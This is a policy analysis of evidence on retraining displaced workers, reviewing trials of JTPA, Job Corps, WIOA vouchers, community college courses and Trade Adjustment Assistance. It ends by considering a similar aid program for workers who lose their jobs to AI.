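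The JTPA trial tested more than courses. Women gained most when staff had recommended on-the-job training, job-search help or other services. Among adults recommended for classroom training, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance, which is a reason not to treat the JTPA result as proof that courses work. In the older meta-analysis by Greenberg and coauthors, however, classroom skills training did raise earnings.

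A 1996 follow-up by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, probably contributed to the impression that JTPA failed. It used Social Security records to track the sample for five years. By the fifth year, the earnings of people offered JTPA services were no longer distinguishable from the control group's, for adults or for youths. This doesn't show that the adults' gain had vanished, because earnings vary too much for a sample this size to reliably detect a gain of a few hundred dollars. In short, JTPA modestly helped low-income adults for at least two and a half years and had no measurable benefit for youths.

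### Job Corps

Job Corps is a much more intensive program. It takes disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, most of whom live at a center while they study for a high school credential and learn a trade. The average participant stays about eight months. In the mid-1990s, a lottery covered nearly all eligible applicants nationwide and barred about 6,000 of them from the program for three years. Because the evaluators studied the whole program and not only sites that volunteered, the result describes Job Corps as it ran.

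Peter Schochet, John Burghardt and Sheena McConnell published the main findings in 2008. Participants gained more credentials, committed fewer crimes and, by the fourth year, earned about 12 percent more than they would have otherwise. Tax records showed that the earnings gain then disappeared for the group as a whole but persisted for those who had been 20 to 24 when they applied. The program cost about $16,500 per participant in 1990s prices, which was more than it returned, except possibly for this older group.

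According to Work Shift's summary of Roodman and Massenkoff, the Job Corps evaluation found essentially no impact. That is accurate for the long-run earnings of the whole sample, but it leaves out the early gains, the drop in crime and the better results for older participants. In both big federal trials, training appeared to do more for adults, or for people in their early twenties, than for teenagers. A pooled average that includes many young trainees may therefore understate what the same courses would do for a 45-year-old.

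### Whether the averages apply to displaced workers

Other differences suggest that training would benefit displaced workers less. Attending class costs an experienced displaced worker more than it costs a low-income trainee. Most of the average gain also plausibly comes from helping people find work when they would otherwise have had none. That does little for long-tenured American workers, whose losses come mostly from lower pay in their next job.

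How much training would help a displaced worker also depends on whether the gain carries over in dollars or in percentages. The worker in the earlier example lost $12,000 a year when her pay fell from $60,000 to $48,000. If training adds $1,000 a year, as it does for a low-income trainee, it makes up a twelfth of that loss. If it raises her pay by the same percentage as JTPA did for women who were offered training, it adds about $4,600 a year, or 38 percent of the loss. She might gain more if a course returned her to something like her old occupation. But the percentage assumption is generous, because part of the gain for low-income women came from people with no earnings starting to earn, and she already has a job.

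The JTPA trial can't settle this because it left out the program's displaced-worker stream. *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?*, a later non-randomized study by Andersson, Holzer and colleagues, found that training under the Workforce Investment Act in two states produced moderate gains for low-income adults and none for displaced workers. But the study could have missed a gain for displaced workers if those with the worst prospects were the most likely to enroll.

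Two trials from the 1980s randomized displaced workers. In one, New Jersey offered people who had held their last job for at least three years either help with job search or the same help plus a training place. The job-search help got people back to work sooner. Only about 15 percent of those offered training took it, so the trial could show little about how well the courses worked. The low take-up may mean that most experienced workers, given the choice, preferred to look for a job.

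In the Texas trial, evaluators in Houston compared people who received job-search help with people who received the same help and could then take a classroom course. Both groups did better than the control group for a time, but the course added almost no gain beyond that of the cheaper job-search help. Leigh (1990), in *Does Training Work for Displaced Workers?*, reviewed these and similar projects and concluded that job-search assistance worked and that there was no clear evidence that adding training improved on its results.

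These trials were small and are now forty years old, and the Houston courses may have been a poor test. Many participants there were well-paid professional and technical staff laid off by oil and petrochemical firms, but the college mostly offered courses in manual and technical trades, such as air-conditioning repair.

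## Federal training vouchers and college courses for laid-off workers

The Houston and New Jersey trials tested programs that no longer exist. Laid-off workers can now ask for a training voucher under WIOA, the current federal training law, or enroll at a community college on their own. Economists have studied both options with larger samples and better records than they had in the 1980s. College courses look more promising for displaced workers, but the evidence for them relies on matching students with similar workers who didn't enroll, which is weaker than the lottery used in the main study of vouchers.

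### How a displaced worker gets a voucher

A laid-off worker would start at an American Job Center, a local office that brings several public employment programs together. Anyone can use its computers and job listings, and a counselor can also assess the worker's skills and help plan a job search. The main evaluation of the system, Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018), covers the last years of the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), which the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) replaced. WIA required people to get basic help first, then counseling, then training. WIOA dropped that order and merged the first two into one tier. This changed little in practice, since some offices had already counted a brief conversation with the greeter as basic help.

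The money comes from two funds that offer nearly the same services. The adult fund is open to anyone aged 18 or over, but people with low incomes or on public assistance get priority for training when money is short. The dislocated worker fund covers people who lost a job and are unlikely to return to their old occupation or industry, people whose plant closed or made large cuts, self-employed people put out of work by a weak economy, and homemakers who have lost the income they depended on. It does not require three years with one employer, so it also serves people who never held a job for long. According to Andersson and colleagues, almost everyone in the dislocated worker fund could also get help from the adult fund. WIOA lets local boards move all of the money from one fund to the other.

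Most local areas in the Mathematica evaluation required voucher applicants to have a minimum level of education or a minimum score on a basic skills test. Applicants also had to research occupations and courses and write a training plan, which some offices used as a test of motivation. Anyone who could get a Pell grant, the federal grant for low-income students, had to use it before WIA money. Successful applicants received an "individual training account," a voucher for a course in a skill that local employers wanted, from a provider on the local area's approved list. The median voucher in 2012 was worth $3,000, and only about one in twenty was worth more than $8,000. Local areas often ran out of training money, and eligible people then had to wait.

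### How many people get training, and who pays

In the year to June 2025, the dislocated worker fund served 187,108 people and paid for training for 37,119 of them, or about 20 percent, according to the Department of Labor's *Statewide Performance Report WIOA Adult PY 2024* (2025). That share had fallen since the year before, as the department's *WIOA Titles I and III National Performance Summary* shows. The adult fund served 250,160 people, some of whom also appear in the dislocated worker count, and paid for training for 109,506, or about 44 percent. About 1.1 million long-tenured workers lose their jobs in an average year, so the dislocated worker fund trains roughly one person for every 30 of them.

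Forty-five percent of the people served by the dislocated worker fund were 45 or older, so they had fewer working years left for a course to pay off. Among all participants employed six months after leaving, median pay was $9,897 a quarter, or about $40,000 a year.

The adult fund received about $881 million for the year that began in July 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Service Data for the Adult Activities Program*. Congress gave it $775 million in 2015, or about $1 billion in 2023 prices. The dislocated worker fund got $1.24 billion in 2015. Both 2015 figures come from *Federal Job Training Fails Again* (Muhlhausen 2017), a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation. This money also pays for counselors and offices, so only part of it reaches training providers.

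Congress came close to renewing the law in late 2024. In April 2026 the House education committee approved a new version 19 to 14, along party lines (Bloomberg Law, *GOP Workforce Training Bill Advances Through House Committee*, 2026). In May the bill was awaiting a vote by the full House. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Advocates disagree about how much has changed since 2024. Ravnitzky-Silberglied (2026), in *A Stronger Workforce for America Act of 2026 Introduced*, writes for the National Association of Workforce Boards that the text stays close to the version that nearly passed. Evans (2026), in *WIOA Reauthorization is Back, but Partisan Changes Complicate its Path Forward*, sees cuts and consolidation that make passage unlikely.

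The consolidation goes back to President Trump's May 2025 budget proposal, which would have cut the Department of Labor's funding by nearly 35 percent and merged workforce programs into one "Make America Skilled Again" grant, according to *The Status of WIOA Reauthorization in 2025* (2025), an article from the software vendor myOneFlow. The 2026 bill has a provision with the same name. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America's workforce law is stuck in 2014* welcomes it as a step toward letting states combine training with safety-net programs. NAWB, the workforce boards' association, objects that the funding levels would weaken the system's response to AI. One merged grant would presumably also end the separate fund for dislocated workers. Whether that matters depends on how much the fund's training helps them.

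### The Gold Standard trial

Congress had asked for an evaluation of WIA by 2005, but the Department of Labor did not launch one until 2008. It named the trial the "Gold Standard Evaluation" and hired Mathematica Policy Research to run it. The evaluators drew 30 local areas at random from a list of 487 that served nearly everyone in the program, and 26 of those 30 took part, along with two replacements. This is a clear improvement on the JTPA study, in which most of the areas that evaluators approached refused. Between November 2011 and April 2013, a lottery divided more than 35,000 people whom staff had found eligible for counseling into three groups:

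- The voucher group, with 31,304 people, could get everything WIA offered, including money for training.
- The counseling group, with 2,181 people, could get basic help and counseling, but no WIA training money for 15 months.
- The basic group, with 2,180 people, could get only basic help for 15 months.

The trial left out veterans and people in Trade Adjustment Assistance. The evaluators surveyed participants after 15 and 30 months and collected 36 months of earnings records that employers had reported to the government. The records miss self-employment and cash jobs, while the survey depends on people's memories and on who answers.

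| Group | Enrolled in any training within 30 months | Earnings over 30 months, survey | Earnings over 36 months, employer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher | 50% | $39,528 | $46,509 |
| Counseling | 41% | $43,211 | $47,960 |
| Basic | 34% | $36,079 | $44,664 |

Counseling raised earnings by about $7,100, or 20 percent, compared with the basic group in the survey, but by only $3,300, or 7 percent, in the employer records. The smaller figure is easier to believe, because people in the counseling group got an average of only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help, along with more workshops and skills assessments. The gain in the employer records disappeared after about two years, and the 7 percent result was no longer statistically significant once the evaluators adjusted for their many comparisons. Still, counseling cost so little that it paid for itself on either measure.

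The evaluators detected no benefit from access to training money. The voucher group earned $3,700 less than the counseling group in the survey and $1,500 less in the employer records, though chance could explain both gaps. Most of the shortfall came in the first year, when more of the voucher group were in class, an effect known as lock-in. In the third year, the voucher group earned about $150 more per quarter, but chance could explain that too. The evaluators estimated that offering vouchers had a net cost to society of about $5,000 per person over 30 months.

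Muhlhausen concluded from the 15-month results that federal training was ineffective, and predicted that the longer follow-up would not change that. He was right about earnings. But one harm he listed was that people with access to training money were less likely to have jobs with health insurance, and that was no longer true at 30 months, when 69 percent of employed people in the voucher group had jobs that offered it, compared with 66 percent in the counseling group.

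### How much the trial can rule out

Defenders of training can reasonably object that many people in the counseling group trained anyway, with their own money or other grants, so access to vouchers raised the share who trained by only 9 percentage points. If training adds $2,000 a year, or $500 a quarter, to each trainee's pay, a 9-point difference would produce an average gap between the groups of just $45 a quarter, far too small for this trial to detect. Employer records show the voucher group earning $199 more in the ninth quarter, and even that difference could be due to chance. If the additional trainees accounted for all of it, each earned about $2,200 more that quarter, a rate of almost $9,000 a year. So the trial could have missed an effect several times larger than the average in other trials. It shows that giving local offices training money did little for the average person they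 served, but it is much weaker evidence about the courses themselves.

The courses were also short, typically about five months for people who finished, and a fifth of the trainees in the voucher group left a program without completing it. Of those who trained for a specific occupation, only 41 percent found a job in it. WIOA was meant to bring courses closer to what employers want, but in the latest year only 38 percent of trainees supported by the dislocated worker fund got training-related jobs, according to the Department of Labor, whose measure may not be comparable with the 41 percent figure.

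The third complaint, that the follow-up was too brief, is more open to dispute. Mathematica Policy Research thought later gains were unlikely because the groups' training rates had converged by the second year, the typical trainee finished about eight months into the study, and most earlier studies that found gains saw them within three years. A longer study supports that view for displaced workers who use WIA vouchers. Carolyn Heinrich and colleagues matched trainees in 12 states with people who had used WIA services without training, and dislocated workers who trained still had no gain after four years.

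### Why vouchers seem to help low-income adults more

The Heinrich study did find gains for people in the adult fund. So did Andersson and colleagues, who studied about 76,000 people registered for WIA between 1999 and 2005 in two unnamed states, one on the Atlantic coast and one in the Midwest. They compared people who got training with people in the same state and fund who got only other services, matching them on education, local labor market, last employer and three years of earlier earnings. The table shows both studies' estimates of the effect of training on quarterly earnings, as summarized in the Mathematica report. The Heinrich figures are in 2005 dollars and the Andersson figures in 2008 dollars.

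| Study and group | 1st quarter after entry | 5th quarter | 10th quarter | 16th quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, adult women | −$220 | +$451 | +$835 | +$917 |
| Heinrich, adult men | +$192 | +$497 | +$585 | +$1,285 |
| Heinrich, dislocated women | −$629 | −$883 | −$39 | −$2 |
| Heinrich, dislocated men | −$447 | −$574 | −$49 | −$164 |
| Andersson, Atlantic state, adults | −$597 | −$11 | +$393 | no data |
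| Andersson, Atlantic state, dislocated | −$939 | −$478 | −$155 | no data |
| Andersson, Midwestern state, adults | −$688 | +$24 | +$405 | no data |
| Andersson, Midwestern state, dislocated | −$1,258 | −$662 | +$163 | no data |

Dislocated workers lost more in the first year than the adult group because they had earned substantially more before they registered, so they gave up more pay while in training (the lock-in effect). Lock-in does not explain why they still had no gain in the third and fourth years, well after the courses had ended.

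The type of job the courses lead to better explains those later years. In the Gold Standard trial, the most popular subjects were truck driving and health care, including nursing assistance and medical coding, followed by welding and business. About half of the voucher group's most recent jobs were as health aides, retail sales workers, information and record clerks, drivers or people who move goods. The voucher group earned an average of $13.76 an hour (roughly $20 in today's money), close to the $14.06 that people in the trial had earned in their last job before it. Such a job can be an improvement for someone who has been out of work for years, as about a quarter of the people in the trial had been, but someone who used to earn twice as much could probably have got it without a voucher.

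Changing industry may also cost displaced workers more, as it seems to have done for Pennsylvania's manufacturing workers. Andersson and colleagues found that training clearly changed which industry most groups ended up working in, but found little sign that it got people into better firms. Adults in one state made modest gains in firm quality, but dislocated workers did not.

The contrast may also come partly from who signs up, if the dislocated workers who choose training have the worst prospects. Andersson and colleagues found little difference in past earnings between people who trained and people who did not, particularly in the Atlantic state, and a second statistical method gave similar results. This suggests the two groups had similar motivation and ability, which tend to affect past pay, but they could still differ in whether employers are hiring in their old occupations, such as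 bookkeeping. In the adult fund, the bias could run the other way. Mathematica Policy Research suggests that the adults who stood to gain most may have been the most likely to enroll, which would exaggerate the benefit.

The Gold Standard trial's survey and employer records gave conflicting results for dislocated workers. In the survey, access to vouchers reduced dislocated workers' earnings by about $8,200 over 30 months, and adults' earnings by only about $400. But in the employer records, dislocated workers in the voucher group were earning about $500 a quarter more than those in the counseling group by the end of the study. The trial was probably too small to measure the effect on dislocated workers separately.

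### Courses at community colleges

Most laid-off people who retrain do so without WIOA. In Ohio, nearly 88,000 people enrolled at a public college or technical center after a layoff between 2004 and 2011, while 27,000 retrained through WIA, WIOA's predecessor, according to *Further Education During Unemployment*. Colleges offer longer courses, and students can pay with Pell grants, loans and tax credits. Unemployed people in Ohio can keep their benefits while they take any of about 7,000 state-approved courses.

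Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan made the first careful estimates for displaced workers by following long-tenured workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the early 1990s. A full year of community college raised earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. A year of technical courses, including math and science, raised earnings by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while a year of less technical courses added little or nothing. Most people took only a few courses, so the average gain from enrolling was 6 to 8 percent.

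For the worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $48,000, a 29 percent raise would come to $13,900 a year, more than the $12,000 she lost. At the 14 percent that men gained, she would recover $6,700, a little over half. With the right subject, one year of study might raise pay as much as more than two years would at the average return to schooling. But the Washington estimates change with the statistical model, and the people who choose and pass technical courses probably differ from those who don't, so a laid-off clerk whom a counselor steers into an electronics course may not gain 14 percent. Jacobson and colleagues also note that some people enroll for reasons other than a new career, such as meeting people who might know of a job, or taking a photography class while they wait for an offer. Such students would lower the average return for the less technical subjects.

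Leung and Pei's Ohio study, *Further Education During Unemployment*, is more recent and much larger. It uses 1.9 million unemployment insurance claims to compare people who enrolled within two years of a layoff with similar people who did not, matched using detailed earnings histories. The two groups' earnings were almost the same in the five years before enrollment. Leung and Pei first tested this kind of matching against the JTPA experiment, which used a lottery, and it came close to the experiment's results.

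For about two years after enrolling, students earned less than the comparison group. In the third and fourth years they earned $348 a quarter more, or about 6 percent. Leung and Pei treat this as a minimum, because people who find a good job soon after a layoff have little reason to enroll, so they are overrepresented in the comparison group. Some of that group may also have studied at private colleges, which the state's records miss. Among the earliest claimants, the only ones the study could follow for ten years, the gain had grown to 13 percent by the end. A study that ended after 30 months would have captured the two years of lower earnings and almost none of the later gains.

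The gains came mostly from people who moved to a new industry, above all health care. This simple count can't prove that health courses caused the gains, but it is consistent with other community college research, which finds good returns to health programs and mixed returns to short certificates. People who enrolled during the Great Recession also gained more than others. They missed fewer job offers while studying, and they looked for work as hiring recovered. Workers who lost their jobs to AI in a slump would also miss fewer offers while studying, but they would return to a better job market only if hiring recovered.

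The 6 percent gain is worth about $1,400 a year. Tuition and fees at Ohio's public institutions averaged $6,400 a year in 2010, so a student who paid full price for one year would need more than four years of higher earnings to recover that amount, and longer to make up for the two years of low earnings. Most of the gain also came from more people having work, but being out of work is not the main source of long-tenured workers' losses. The Ohio study includes many people who were not long-tenured, since 20 weeks of work in a year was enough to qualify for benefits.

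Only about 4 percent of the claims in the Ohio study led to enrollment. The people who enrolled chose to, and presumably many had a particular job in mind, enough savings to get by, or a college nearby. The study gives a fair idea of what college did for them, but it can't show what would happen if a government persuaded a large share of the other 96 percent to enroll.

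## Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance offered much more than a $3,000 WIOA voucher, but only to people who lost work to imports or to production moving abroad. Laid-off workers who apply for a WIOA voucher do not have to show why they lost their jobs. The trade program's record is useful evidence on retraining because, unlike most training trials, it concerns displaced workers. It also shows how well a government can single out one cause of job loss, which a similar program for AI would have to do.

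### How workers qualified and what they received

Before a plant's workers could receive Trade Adjustment Assistance, someone had to file a petition for them. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, obtained records of about 84,000 petitions from 1974 to 2016. Groups of three or more workers filed 38 percent of them, employers filed 36 percent, and unions and state career centers filed the rest. A Department of Labor supervisor assigned each petition to an investigator in Washington, who could subpoena the company's records and had to decide whether the plant had lost sales to imports or moved production abroad. From 2002, workers also qualified if their plant supplied or bought from a firm that met either condition. Approval, known as certification, usually covered everyone the plant laid off from a year before the petition to two years after the decision.

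Certified workers then enrolled individually. Under the rules in force from 2002, the program paid for up to two years of occupational training. When a worker's unemployment benefits ran out, normally after 26 weeks, it continued the same weekly payment for another 26 weeks, and for 52 more if the worker was in training, for a total of two years of income support. People who were about to retire, among others, could get a waiver and collect the first 26 weeks of these extended payments without training. Other benefits included a tax credit for health insurance, wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over, and money for moving to a new job, though moving and job-search costs made up less than 0.1 percent of spending. The program spent about $7,500 a year on training and $15,000 on income support for the median recipient.

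### Expansion, cuts and the 2022 lapse

The idea for Trade Adjustment Assistance came from the president of the United Steelworkers, who proposed aid for workers displaced by trade to a presidential commission in 1954. The commission voted it down 16 to 1, but Congress adopted it in 1962 as part of a law that let President Kennedy cut tariffs. An early evaluation, *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980), lists the program's goals as easing workers' transition, compensating them for economic injury and reducing political pressure for trade protection.

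The program helped nobody for more than six years. According to Equitable Growth, the tariff commission rejected all 26 petitions filed in that time. The law required that imports resulting from a trade agreement be the major cause of the job loss, and the commission interpreted that strictly. It approved the first petitions in November 1969.

The Trade Act of 1974 loosened the eligibility test, raised the payments and gave officials 60 days to decide. The program then certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. But the Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. Congress also cut the payments. Later laws extended aid to workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada and, in 2009, to service workers for the first time. The 2009 law also allowed up to two and a half years of payments for people in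 training. About 280,000 workers were certified in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980.

A 2015 law extended the program but scheduled its end, and Congress did not renew it in time, so the U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to certify new workers since July 1, 2022. Workers and employers kept filing petitions, and in December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were pending, according to the fact sheet *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024). The department closed its online filing system in May 2025 but still accepts petitions by fax and email. Congress has continued to fund benefits for people already in the program, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

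Senators introduced a bill to revive the program in April 2025, and House Democrats followed in March 2026. The House bill, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (LegiScan, 2026), had 29 Democratic sponsors and no Republican ones, and was still in the Ways and Means Committee in September. Both bills, like the one to renew WIOA, will lapse if Congress does not pass them by January 2027. The Trump administration has proposed finishing the program's wind-down.

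### Comparisons with other unemployed workers

Trade Adjustment Assistance was open to everyone who qualified, so evaluators could not randomly assign workers to it. Mathematica surveyed people who began receiving aid in 1976 and compared them with jobless workers who had only unemployment insurance. In 1981, it concluded that the program had done little to reduce recipients' losses. Mathematica later studied people who entered the program in the late 1980s and found that training had no substantial effect on earnings in the first three years after they claimed unemployment benefits. A reanalysis with more information on workers' old jobs also found no earnings gain.

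In 2011, the economists Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci found no statistical evidence that the program improved recipients' chances of finding work overall. But when they compared recipients who trained with those who didn't, they estimated that training raised the likelihood of employment by 10 to 12 percentage points and cut earnings losses by 8 to 10 points. These estimates probably overstate the benefit of training, since the recipients who didn't train included people with waivers who never intended to work again.

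The most cited evaluation is Mathematica's *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012). Schochet and colleagues matched participants from 26 states, most of whom had lost manufacturing jobs in 2005 or 2006, with other manufacturing workers in the same areas who had claimed unemployment benefits at about the same time. They matched on past pay, tenure, schooling, health, union membership and other characteristics. The table shows their results for the four years after the claim, in 2006 dollars.

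| Year | Weeks worked, participants | Weeks worked, comparison group | Earnings, participants | Earnings, comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 25.5 | $3,053 | $15,728 | −$12,674 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 37.8 | $9,574 | $22,561 | −$12,987 |
| 3 | 28.1 | 37.1 | $13,548 | $20,999 | −$7,451 |
| 4 | 33.0 | 35.0 | $15,917 | $19,189 | −$3,273 |

Over the whole period, participants earned $37,133 less than the comparison group. Their income was lower even after counting the program's payments.

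In the official synthesis, *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, D'Amico and Schochet (2012) write that by the fourth year participants had "almost entirely closed the gap in employment and earnings." That is fair for weeks worked, but participants still earned $3,273 less than the comparison group, a 17 percent shortfall. The synthesis also gives a more favorable estimate, in which fourth-year earnings were about equal and participants worked about three weeks more. This estimate is more favorable because it compares participants only with people who had exhausted their unemployment benefits.

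There is a good case for that restriction. Ninety-three percent of participants received the program's income support, which began only after ordinary benefits ran out. Most participants were therefore still without work after about six months, while the main comparison group included people who had found a job within weeks. Much of the first-year gap would have appeared even if the program had no effect. But some participants stayed on benefits only because the program offered them training, and leaving out comparison workers who found jobs quickly hides that drawback. Schochet and colleagues think the true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

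The recession that began in December 2007 also affected the result. Among people who claimed benefits in 2006 or later, participants did as well as the comparison group in the fourth year. Among earlier claimants, participants did worse because the comparison workers had found jobs before the recession, while the participants were still in class. Participants under 30 caught up with the comparison group by the middle of the third year, but those aged 60 and over still had not after four years.

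D'Amico and Schochet estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, not counting any benefit from making trade deals easier to pass. To come out ahead, participants would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the main comparison group from the fifth year until retirement. In the fourth year they earned $3,273 less than that group, so their annual earnings relative to it would have had to rise by about $5,400.

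### What happened when the investigator was lenient

In Hyman's records, workers approved for Trade Adjustment Assistance earned about $960 a year less after the training period than denied workers from similar industries. This may be because imports had ruined the approved workers' industry and not because the aid was useless, so Hyman used a quasi-experiment that compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to strict ones.

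Supervisors assign cases mainly by workload but also consider experience with an industry. Suppose two furniture plants with similar, ambiguous records close in the same month. The first plant's petition goes to an investigator who approves 80 percent of cases, and the second's goes to one who approves 50 percent. In Hyman's data, each 10-point increase in an investigator's approval rate raised the chance of approval by about 6 points, so the 30-point gap makes workers at the first plant about 18 points more likely to be eligible for aid. If they later earn $1,300 a year more on average than workers at the second, the effect of approval is $1,300 / 0.18, or about $7,200 a year.

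Hyman measured each investigator's leniency from all their other cases and compared petitions within narrowly defined industries. He linked the petitions to Census Bureau earnings records from 24 states and Washington, D.C. His main sample has about 177,000 displaced workers who had worked steadily for at least two years and earned less than $50,000 a year. The table gives the effect of approval on yearly earnings in 2010 dollars, counting from the year of the decision. The last two columns split the workers by whether participants in their state typically trained for longer or shorter than the median.

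| Years after decision | All workers | Longer-training states | Shorter-training states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$8,117 | −$9,357 | −$5,432 |
| 1 | −$2,658 | −$4,016 | +$459 |
| 2 | +$6,350 | +$4,324 | +$10,002 |
| 3 | +$9,259 | +$7,630 | +$12,371 |
| 4 | +$8,715 | +$6,972 | +$11,692 |
| 5 | +$7,187 | +$6,767 | +$7,731 |
| 6 | +$8,375 | +$9,627 | +$6,971 |
| 7 | +$7,948 | +$9,608 | +$6,318 |
| 8 | +$4,845 | +$5,931 | +$4,202 |
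| 9 | +$5,013 | +$5,777 | +$4,279 |
| 10 | +$979 | no data | no data |

The yearly figures for all workers add up to about $48,000, in line with the ten-year gain of roughly $50,000 that Hyman reports. His pooled estimate of $10,256 a year after training is probably too high, because it is larger than any single year's figure.

Hyman attributes 67 percent of the earnings gain to more time in work and 33 percent to higher wages. Approval added 0.64 quarters of employment a year. He values each extra quarter at a fourth of the average denied worker's yearly earnings, or $5,867, so the added employment is worth about $33,800 over nine years. But denied workers were employed for only 3.14 quarters a year on average, so they earned about $7,470 in each quarter they worked. At that rate, extra employment would account for 86 percent of the gain and higher wages for only 14 percent. Higher wages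 are what long-tenured American workers most need, and the evidence that training raised them is weaker than Hyman's split suggests.

The yearly gain had almost vanished by the tenth year. Hyman suggests that short vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date, and notes that the gain held up better in states with longer training. By the ninth year, however, the two groups of states differed by only about $1,500. Workers in the shorter-training states also gained more in total over the period, about $59,000 against $43,000, because they lost less while training and gained more at first. The margins of error are too wide to show that either group did better. D'Amico and Schochet also found no link between the length of training and results, though their analysis could not establish cause.

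In counties with high unemployment, approval made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to leave the local area and 28 points more likely to change industry. The gains came mainly from people who moved or changed industry, which fits Hyman's view that training helped them escape a depressed local economy. But workers who chose to move might have done better anyway. Schochet and colleagues, by contrast, found that the program had very little effect on whether workers moved.

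### How far to trust the $50,000

Hyman's method requires the choice of investigator to be effectively random within an industry. He checked this and found that workers' age, schooling and past pay were almost unrelated to their investigator's leniency. The method also requires that investigators affect workers only through their decisions, and that a lenient investigator would approve every case that a strict one would. The last condition cannot be fully tested, and it could fail if some investigators were lenient about imports but strict about offshoring.

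The estimate also applies only to borderline cases, where the decision depended on the investigator. It may not hold for a plant that had obviously lost its market to imports. The workers came mostly from stand-alone manufacturing plants and had earned about $27,000 a year before the layoff, so their outcomes are a poor guide to those of an insurance adjuster earning $70,000.

The estimated gain of $50,000 over the decade is hard to accept at face value. It is an average over everyone the approval covered, but only about half of eligible workers received a significant benefit. If all of the gain went to them, each gained about $100,000 over the decade and more than $18,000 in the best year, which would be two-thirds of their old pay. The 95 percent confidence interval for the sixth-year gain of $8,375 runs from about $900 to $15,800, so a much smaller effect is quite possible.

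Hyman's and Mathematica's estimates are similar for the early years. When Schochet and colleagues counted all eligible workers, including those who never used the program, the shortfall was about half of that in their main table. It was roughly $6,300 in the first year, compared with Hyman's $8,100. But for the fourth year, Mathematica estimated a loss of about $1,600 and Hyman a gain of $9,300. Hyman's comparison is better because it does not depend on matching people who chose to participate with people who did not. It is good evidence that the program helped some displaced workers after two lean years, but weaker evidence of how much it helped.

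Hyman calculates a return to society of 9.1 percent a year if raising each tax dollar costs the economy an extra 25 cents. The return falls to 4 percent if the extra cost is 50 cents and to zero at 75 cents. The extra taxes workers paid did not cover the program's spending.

### A version for AI

Work Shift reports that Roodman and Massenkoff find the evidence on the program limited but think a similar one is worth considering for people "demonstrably fired because of AI." Their main reason is that income support gives people time to recover from losing a job, or a whole occupation, before the loss leads to something worse. The 2012 evaluation only modestly supports this argument. Participants had less total income than the comparison group and were less likely to have health insurance after losing their jobs, though their marriages and housing were about as stable.

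A requirement that workers "demonstrably" lost their jobs to AI would be difficult to satisfy. An investigator of import-related layoffs can check whether customers switched to foreign suppliers or whether a production line moved to Mexico. But an insurer might buy AI claims-processing software, stop replacing people who leave, and a year later cut 30 jobs in a reorganization that also follows a bad quarter. The software may have caused all, some or none of those layoffs, and the managers may not know. A rival insurer that never bought the software might lose customers to the first and lay off staff, and those workers would also have lost their jobs to AI. A freelance translator would have no employer to name in a petition.

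Investigators often disagreed even about whether trade had caused a layoff. About 80 percent of the workers in Hyman's data had an investigator who approved between 20 and 80 percent of cases, so similar workers could get different decisions depending on the investigator. Approvals also depended heavily on the administration in power, as their fall under Reagan shows. Petitions filed by employers were about 22 percentage points more likely to be approved than those filed by career centers. An employer might have its own reasons to blame AI for a layoff, or to avoid doing so.

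The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed certifying automation cases using information about the layoff and a Department of Labor list of affected occupations. This would be quicker than investigating each firm from scratch. But a bookkeeper who lost her job in a factory fire might qualify because her occupation was listed, while someone whose employer automated an unlisted job would not.

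Delay is another problem. About 27 percent of participants in the 2012 study had claimed unemployment benefits more than 90 days before they became eligible. The 60-day limit on deciding petitions did not help workers before someone filed one for them. Many eligible workers also never used the program. About half received a significant benefit, and about half of those, or roughly a quarter of all eligible workers, received training paid for by the program. Participation ranged from under 30 percent in some states to over 80 percent in others.

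The program also did not reach most of the people it was meant for. Economists estimate that the United States lost as many as 2 million jobs to competition from China in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

Jacob Leibenluft, a former Biden budget official who wrote the Equitable Growth brief, takes this as a reason not to copy the program's eligibility rules. He argues that officials spent too much effort keeping the wrong people out. He wants better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those hit especially hard by AI. If eligibility must still depend on why a worker lost the job, he thinks workers in high-risk occupations should qualify automatically and the law should cap the number of days between layoff and approval. He also thinks it would be perverse to give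 a well-paid worker who loses a job to AI much more help than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason.

Aid that reaches people may also have a political benefit. Yotam Margalit, a political scientist, found that the president's party lost more votes over job losses to foreign competition in 2004 where officials had denied more of the applications for aid. A program that promises help to workers who lose jobs to AI and then turns most applicants away could do more political harm than no program.

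Opening the program to all long-tenured displaced workers would cost about $19 billion a year, assuming half of the 1.1 million displaced in an average year took part for a year and a half at $22,500 per person per year. Congress appropriated nearly $1 billion for the trade program in fiscal year 2010. The larger program would be worth the money only if gains like those Hyman found for borderline manufacturing cases also held for office workers, and no study of Trade Adjustment Assistance has tested that.

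## European programs and the time training takes to pay

Several European countries spend far more on helping unemployed people into work than a wider version of Trade Adjustment Assistance would cost. In *What Works for the Unemployed?*, Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2025) put Danish spending on active labor market programs at as much as 2 percent of GDP, which would be roughly $600 billion a year in the United States. European governments also keep linked records of people's jobs, benefits and courses, so economists can follow trainees for longer than most American trials have. The longer follow-up matters because training tends to show no benefit soon after a course ends and better results two or three years later.

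### Effects one, two and three years after a program

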